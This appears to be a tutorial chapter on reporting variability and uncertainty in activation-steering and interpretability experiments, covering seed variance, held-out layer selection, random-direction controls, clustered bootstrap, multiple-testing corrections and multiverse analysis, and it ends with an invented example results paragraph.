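Increasing the number of reviews per classifier from 10 to 1,000 barely makes the estimate more precise. Ten classifiers with ten reviews each give an estimate three times as precise as one classifier with 1,000 reviews, with a tenth as many measurements.

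A study of one classifier can't measure how much the effect varies between classifiers trained the same way. With 1,000 reviews, a researcher studying classifier A would report an effect of about 0.40 ± 0.01, using a 95% interval based on the spread between reviews. That interval is correct for A, and it may be enough if A is the classifier people use. As an estimate of the average effect across classifiers trained this way, it is far too narrow, because that average is 0.7.

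The same problem can arise in reverse if every classifier is tested on the same few reviews. The ratings of some reviews may depend heavily on service whichever classifier produces them. If half of the 0.04 comes from such differences between reviews, they contribute 0.02/10 = 0.002 to the variance with ten shared reviews. Adding more reviews reduces this part of the variance, but training more classifiers doesn't.

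## How should variability and uncertainty be reported?

In the example with three classifiers, an effect of 0.40 ± 0.01 was correct for classifier A but not for the average classifier trained the same way. Readers can't tell from the number alone which of the two a researcher means. A report should therefore first state which one the claim is about, since the choice of data, controls and intervals depends on it.

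### State the claim and the population it covers

Asiaee (2026, *Certified Interventional Fidelity*) recommends defining the reported quantity as the average of a score over stated distributions of inputs and interventions. For the restaurant classifiers, this might be the average change in predicted rating, over English restaurant reviews, from adding the service vector at layer 10 with relative strength 0.1. If the claim also covers networks trained with other seeds, or vectors built from other examples, the definition must include them. Writing the definition before running the experiment makes clear which steps the researcher must repeat, and makes it harder to broaden the claim after seeing a good result.

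### Choose the site and strength on separate data

Suppose steering has no effect at any of a model's 32 layers, so each measured effect is just error, averaging zero. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest of the 32 will average about 2.1 standard errors above zero. With a standard error of 0.05 stars, the "best" layer would appear to raise the rating by about 0.10 stars. The chance that at least one layer passes a 5% significance test is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. Testing eight strengths at each layer gives 256 settings, and if those errors are also independent, the expected maximum rises to 2.8 standard errors.

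Errors at different layers are usually correlated, because researchers test every layer on the same inputs and often build all the vectors from the same examples. If every pair of layers has correlation ρ, each error is the sum of a part common to all layers and a part of its own. The common part can't help one layer beat another, so

expected maximum ≈ 2.07 × √(1 − ρ) standard errors

This is 1.46 for ρ = 0.5 and 0.65 for ρ = 0.9. Neighbouring layers are probably more alike than distant ones. If the 32 layers formed eight blocks of four with identical errors, the expected maximum would be 1.42, the same as for eight independent layers. Correlation therefore reduces the bias from choosing the best layer. But a single chance error can also raise the results for several neighbouring layers together, so a smooth hump from layer 8 to layer 12 shouldn't count as five independent confirmations.

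Choosing the layer on one part of the data and measuring its effect on another removes this bias, because the errors in the second measurement didn't influence the choice. Related items, such as two rewrites of the same review, must stay in the same part. Across the 109 distinct settings that Raj selected, the average effect was 0.125 on the validation questions and 0.124 on the test questions, so the bias was negligible there. It may not be negligible in a smaller study with weaker effects. A single split can also give a good result by chance, so *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) repeats the selection and the test over five random splits and includes the variation between splits in its intervals.

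Held-out data corrects the estimated size of the effect, but the chosen layer can still differ from the one where the effect is strongest. Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*, steered a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions about different cultures, and chose layer 26 on development data. On the evaluation data, the best layer was 2 or 3 for multiple-choice questions and 7 or 8 for short answers, depending on the prompt. The average gain at any one setting was under half a percentage point, so much of this difference may be noise. Repeating the selection on resampled validation data would show how often each layer is chosen. A report could then state, for example, that layer 10 was chosen in 55% of resamples and layer 9 in 30%, which is more informative than stating only that layer 10 was best.

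### Show the whole surface in relative units

A heatmap of the effect by layer and relative strength shows whether the chosen layer and strength lie on a broad plateau or an isolated peak, and whether the effect changes sign nearby. The heatmap can use validation data, with the test result for the chosen point reported separately. A second heatmap on the same axes can show the damage to other abilities.

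Intervention strengths should be reported as relative values, with the denominator stated. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) added vectors for mathematical concepts while two models wrote about a more specific concept, and measured strength relative to the median activation length at the last token of a set of reference texts. This moved the text's representation toward the added concept at relative strengths from 0.15 to 0.55 in the larger model and from 0.36 to 0.55 in the smaller one. A study that reported results only at a relative strength of 0.3 would have found that the vectors worked in the larger model but not in the smaller one.

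### Compare with random directions of equal length

Pushing an activation far enough in any direction may change the output. To check for this, one draws each coordinate of a vector from a normal distribution, rescales the vector to the length of the concept vector and adds it at the same site. With B random directions,

p = (1 + number of random directions with at least as large an effect) / (B + 1)

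A test with five random directions can't give a p-value below 1/6, or about 0.17, even if none of them matches the concept vector. With twenty, the minimum is 0.048. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) began with 100 random directions and found that their test could never succeed. They required p < 0.01 after correcting for three kinds of control, but the smallest possible corrected value was 3/101, or about 0.03, so they increased the number of directions to 320.

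Vectors of equal length can change a model's output by very different amounts. Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted the strength of each direction until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. When they tested a vector for resisting sycophancy in a Qwen model, random directions had 26% of the vector's effect on average, and directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to it had 73%.

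In thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the concept vector (here, the cosines had a standard deviation of 0.014). Beating random directions therefore shows that the intervention's direction matters, but many other directions might work nearly as well. A stricter control reverses the labels of randomly chosen pairs of examples and recomputes the difference of means. Raj's vectors beat the top of the range for random directions of equal length at 96% of the settings, and the top of the range for vectors from shuffled labels at 72%.

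A result in which a shuffled vector outperforms the original is hard to interpret, though. If most of the individual differences lie along one line, adding them with random signs often gives another vector along that line. In Luo and colleagues' test, a quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the original. Reporting these cosines therefore helps, and it requires no further runs of the model.

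Comparing a concept vector with random directions tests the vector. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends also testing the method, by running the same analysis on a network with random weights. It reports that for probes this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

### Report damage to unrelated outputs

Researchers learn little about service from a vector that lowers the predicted rating of every review. They should measure outputs that the concept shouldn't affect, including some they didn't use to choose the strength. Raj chose strengths that kept three benchmarks within a limit, then ran two other tests. At the three-point limit, accuracy on mathematical word problems fell by 10 percentage points on average, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%. The mathematics test had only 64 questions, so the fall was statistically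 clear in just 14 of 56 cases.

Cases where the concept should have the opposite effect, or none, are especially useful. Luo and colleagues' vector was supposed to make models correct users who were wrong. It raised the score for correcting them in all four combinations of two models and two measures. In three of the four, it also lowered the score for agreeing with users who were right, which suggests the vector made the models more likely to contradict users in general. For a service vector, the equivalent check would use reviews that never mention service.

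### Standard deviations, standard errors and confidence intervals

Papers often write "±0.04" without saying what it means. Suppose that three training seeds give effects with a standard deviation of 0.04.

| Quantity | Formula | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | s | 0.04 | How much individual seeds differ |
| Standard error | s/√n | 0.023 | How uncertain the average over seeds is |
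| Half-width of the 95% interval | t × s/√n | 0.10 | How far the interval extends on each side of the average |

Using more seeds makes the average more precise, so the standard error shrinks. The standard deviation stays about the same because the networks still differ from one another as much as before. If the experiment were repeated many times and a 95% confidence interval computed each time, 95% of those intervals would contain the true average.

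The multiplier t is 4.30 for three seeds, compared with 1.96 for a large sample, because three values give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. A measured standard deviation of 0.04 is compatible with a true one from 0.02 to 0.25. Using 1.96 would give an interval of ±0.045, and such intervals would contain the true average only 81% of the time. At the same standard deviation, the t interval would be ±0.05 with five seeds and ±0.03 with ten. These figures assume that the effects are roughly normally distributed across seeds, and three values are too few to check this.

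For the Causal Proxy Model trained on BERT, the L2 error was 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.03 over three seeds, so the interval is about ±0.07. The best earlier method's error of 0.74 is far outside it. If the results at two layers each have that standard deviation and come from separate seeds, the difference between them is also uncertain by about ±0.07. Three seeds are therefore enough to establish the improvement over earlier methods, but not to show that layer 10 is better than layer 8 by 0.03. Using the same seeds at both layers and analysing the difference within each seed can help if seeds that give a low error at one layer tend to give a low error at the other.

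A very narrow interval can also come from a coarse measure. In experiments in *What Would Falsify It?*, the interventions left the generated text unchanged in 97% to 99.6% of cases, which produced intervals of [0, 0]. The text changes only when a different word becomes the most probable, so these intervals don't rule out changes in the probabilities. Reporting a continuous measure, such as a difference in logits, would avoid this problem.

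Ordinary intervals also assume that the researcher didn't use the results to decide when to stop testing. Someone who adds test inputs until the interval excludes zero will get false positives more than 5% of the time. Asiaee gives intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks.

### Resample related items together

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty without a separate formula for each statistic. Given 500 reviews, a researcher draws 500 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recomputes the effect. The researcher repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the 95% confidence interval.

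This works only if the items are independent. Gangloff's study of mathematical concept vectors shows how much the choice of items can matter. It covers 97 structures, such as groups, rings and fields, which form 520 pairs in which one structure is a special case of the other. Every field is a ring, for instance, but most rings aren't fields. The study compares how texts about fields score on the "ring" vector, relative to texts about rings, with how texts about rings score on the "field" vector, relative to texts about fields. If the vectors captured the relation between the two structures, the first relative score should be higher. In one model, it was higher for 56% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

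If the 520 pairs were independent, the standard error would be √(0.56 × 0.44/520) = 0.022 and the interval would run from 52% to 60%, which excludes chance. But all the pairs that include "ring" depend on the same texts about rings. Gangloff therefore resampled the 97 structures and recomputed the percentage from all the pairs among the structures drawn. This gave an interval from 47% to 65%, which includes chance and is about as wide as 117 independent pairs would give.

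When items fall into separate groups of equal size m, and items in the same group have correlation r, the variance of the average increases by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)r

With ten rewrites of each review and r = 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the interval should be 1.9 times as wide. The increase can also be smaller. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) resampled whole groups of related questions, which widened the intervals in their three main analyses by 9%, 21% and 30% and didn't change which ones excluded zero. Resampling by group takes no extra runs of the model, so there is little reason to skip it.

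The bootstrap is unreliable with three seeds. Three values allow just ten different resamples, and the usual 95% bootstrap interval runs from the lowest value to the highest. That range contains the true median across seeds only 75% of the time. A t-based interval is safer with so few seeds.

### Correct for testing many sites

A researcher who chooses one site on validation data and tests only that site on new data doesn't need to correct for the search. A claim about several layers, such as "the effect is significant at layers 8, 9 and 12", requires a correction for multiple tests. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of 32 layers needs p < 0.05/32 ≈ 0.0016. Holm's correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/32, the next smallest with 0.05/31, and so on until a p-value misses its threshold. It limits the chance of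 any false positive just as well and never detects fewer effects than Bonferroni's.

These corrections can be too strict when results are correlated across layers. An alternative is to run the complete layer sweep for every random direction and record its largest effect. If the concept vector's largest effect exceeds nearly all of those, choosing the best layer is unlikely to explain the result alone, because each random direction was also tested at all 32 layers.

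When researchers test thousands of features, they may accept a few false positives in exchange for finding more real effects. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) selects 129 features while controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported features, at 10%. This guarantee applies to the average over repeated studies, so more than 10% of the features in any particular list could be false. The paper's suggested wording, that at most 10% of the 129 features are false, is therefore too strong.

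### Stability thresholds for circuits

When the result is a circuit, an interval around one number isn't enough, because the set of selected edges can change. Méloux and colleagues make three recommendations:

- **Report stability.** Resample the inputs, rerun the whole search each time, and report the average Jaccard index between the circuits. Also report how much the circuits' error varies relative to its mean.
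- **Report sensitivity to settings.** Justify the chosen settings, vary them, and disclose it if the mechanism appears only under particular ones.
- **Vary the intervention.** Change the amount of noise or the source of the replacement activations, and show where the circuit changes.

One tentative proposal is to call a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples, and to add an explicit caveat otherwise. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.8 share 89% of their edges. If each has ten edges, replacing one edge gives an index of 9/11 = 0.82, just above the threshold, while replacing two gives 8/12 = 0.67.

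Only one of the eight combinations of model and task that Méloux and colleagues resampled would meet this standard, and its circuit has a single edge. Stability can't be the only criterion, since a search that always returned the same uninformative edge would score 1. Researchers should report the index together with how often the circuit disagrees with the full model. Méloux and colleagues say that a principled threshold will need wider discussion. Until there is evidence that circuits scoring above 0.8 hold up better in later tests, a lower score seems best treated as a reason to add caveats.

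### Reporting all reasonable choices

A multiverse analysis repeats a study under every reasonable combination of choices. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) describes the choices as a tree with a different result at the end of each branch, and argues that a result found on only a few branches isn't robust. Committing to one branch in advance prevents researchers from choosing a branch for its result, but it doesn't show what results the other branches would give. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) found in a replication that claims about which training algorithm was better depended heavily on the learning rate.

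A common way to present the results is a specification curve, which *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) describes as an ordered plot of all the estimates that also shows the choices behind each one. The number of combinations grows quickly. Eight layers, four strengths, three token positions, five sets of examples and two output measures give 960, the same number as in a reanalysis in *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026).

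Including poorly chosen settings can make a real effect look fragile. Suppose steering raises the rating by 0.3 stars at four suitable settings and does nothing at twelve unsuitable ones. The average increase is 0.075 stars, and only a quarter of the settings work. Adding sixteen more useless settings would halve both figures, even though the network hasn't changed. *Boba* (2020) presents a tool for running multiverse analyses that lets researchers remove unreasonable combinations. It replicates two published multiverses and finds that some of the statistical models fitted the data badly enough to affect the conclusions. The criteria for removal shouldn't depend on the effect being measured. For example, a researcher might exclude strengths that make the text incoherent, but not layers where the vector failed to work.

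It also helps to separate choices that are part of the claim from choices that shouldn't matter. If a concept affects the output through layer 10, steering at layer 2 may well fail, and this wouldn't count against the claim. But the effect shouldn't depend on which letter stands for which answer. Gao and colleagues tested this with vectors meant to shift a model's judgment of whether behaviour was taboo, normal or expected. They built the vectors from questions where A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then reassigned the letters. With the original letters, steering moved the score difference between the intended answer and its alternative by 4.63. When A meant expected, B taboo and C normal, steering moved the difference between the old letters by 3.00 and the difference between the intended meanings by −0.33, so the vectors had mostly encoded the letters. On another dataset, about everyday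 social behaviour, they followed the meanings more closely.

### What a small study can afford

For one concept, testing 32 layers at eight strengths on 500 reviews takes 128,000 model runs. Testing 20 random directions the same way would raise the total to 2.7 million, and repeating everything for three training seeds would raise it to 8 million. Raj saved computation by first testing every layer at only two strengths, one positive and one negative, and then testing all eight strengths in a window of nine layers around the best one. For a 32-layer model, this takes at most 136 settings instead of 256.

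A small study can do much less and still support a limited claim:

1. Divide the inputs into validation and test sets, keeping related items together.
2. On 100 validation inputs, test every fourth layer at three relative strengths (2,400 runs for 32 layers).
3. On 500 test inputs, compare the chosen setting with no intervention (1,000 runs).
4. Test 20 random directions of equal length at that setting (10,000 runs).
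5. Measure the effect on 500 unrelated inputs, with and without the intervention (1,000 runs).
6. Compute a bootstrap interval that resamples related items together, and publish all 24 validation results (no further runs).

This takes 14,400 runs, about a ninth of the computation needed for the full sweep without controls. The coarse grid could miss an effect that exists only in a narrow range, so a null result would be weak evidence that there is no effect. A positive result would apply only to the one network and one set of concept examples tested. If computation is left over, rebuilding the vector from new examples or testing another training seed will usually be more informative than using a finer grid.

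### A model results paragraph

All the numbers in this example are invented.

> We estimated how much a "good service" vector raises the ratings predicted by 16-layer sentiment classifiers that differ only in their training seed. For each of five classifiers, we computed the vector as a difference of means from 200 training reviews. We chose the layer and strength on 300 validation reviews, testing every second layer at relative strengths of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 (the added vector's length divided by the average activation length at that layer). The chosen layers were 8, 10, 10, 10 and 12, always at strength 0.1. The vector raised the predicted rating by an average of 0.31 stars on 1,000 test reviews and 0.34 on the validation reviews. The standard deviation across classifiers was 0.06, giving a 95% interval of 0.24 to 0.38 for the average effect over new seeds on these test reviews. For these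 five classifiers, resampling each original review together with its rewrites gave an interval of 0.28 to 0.34. Twenty random directions of equal length per classifier changed the rating by between −0.04 and +0.05 stars. On 500 reviews that never mention service, the vector raised the rating by 0.06 stars (95% interval 0.02 to 0.10), so its effect was not confined to service. Accuracy at predicting the reviewer's own rating changed by −0.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.1 to +0.3). On the validation reviews, strength 0.2 had a larger effect but lowered accuracy by three points. The supplementary heatmaps show the effect and the change in accuracy for all 24 settings in each classifier.
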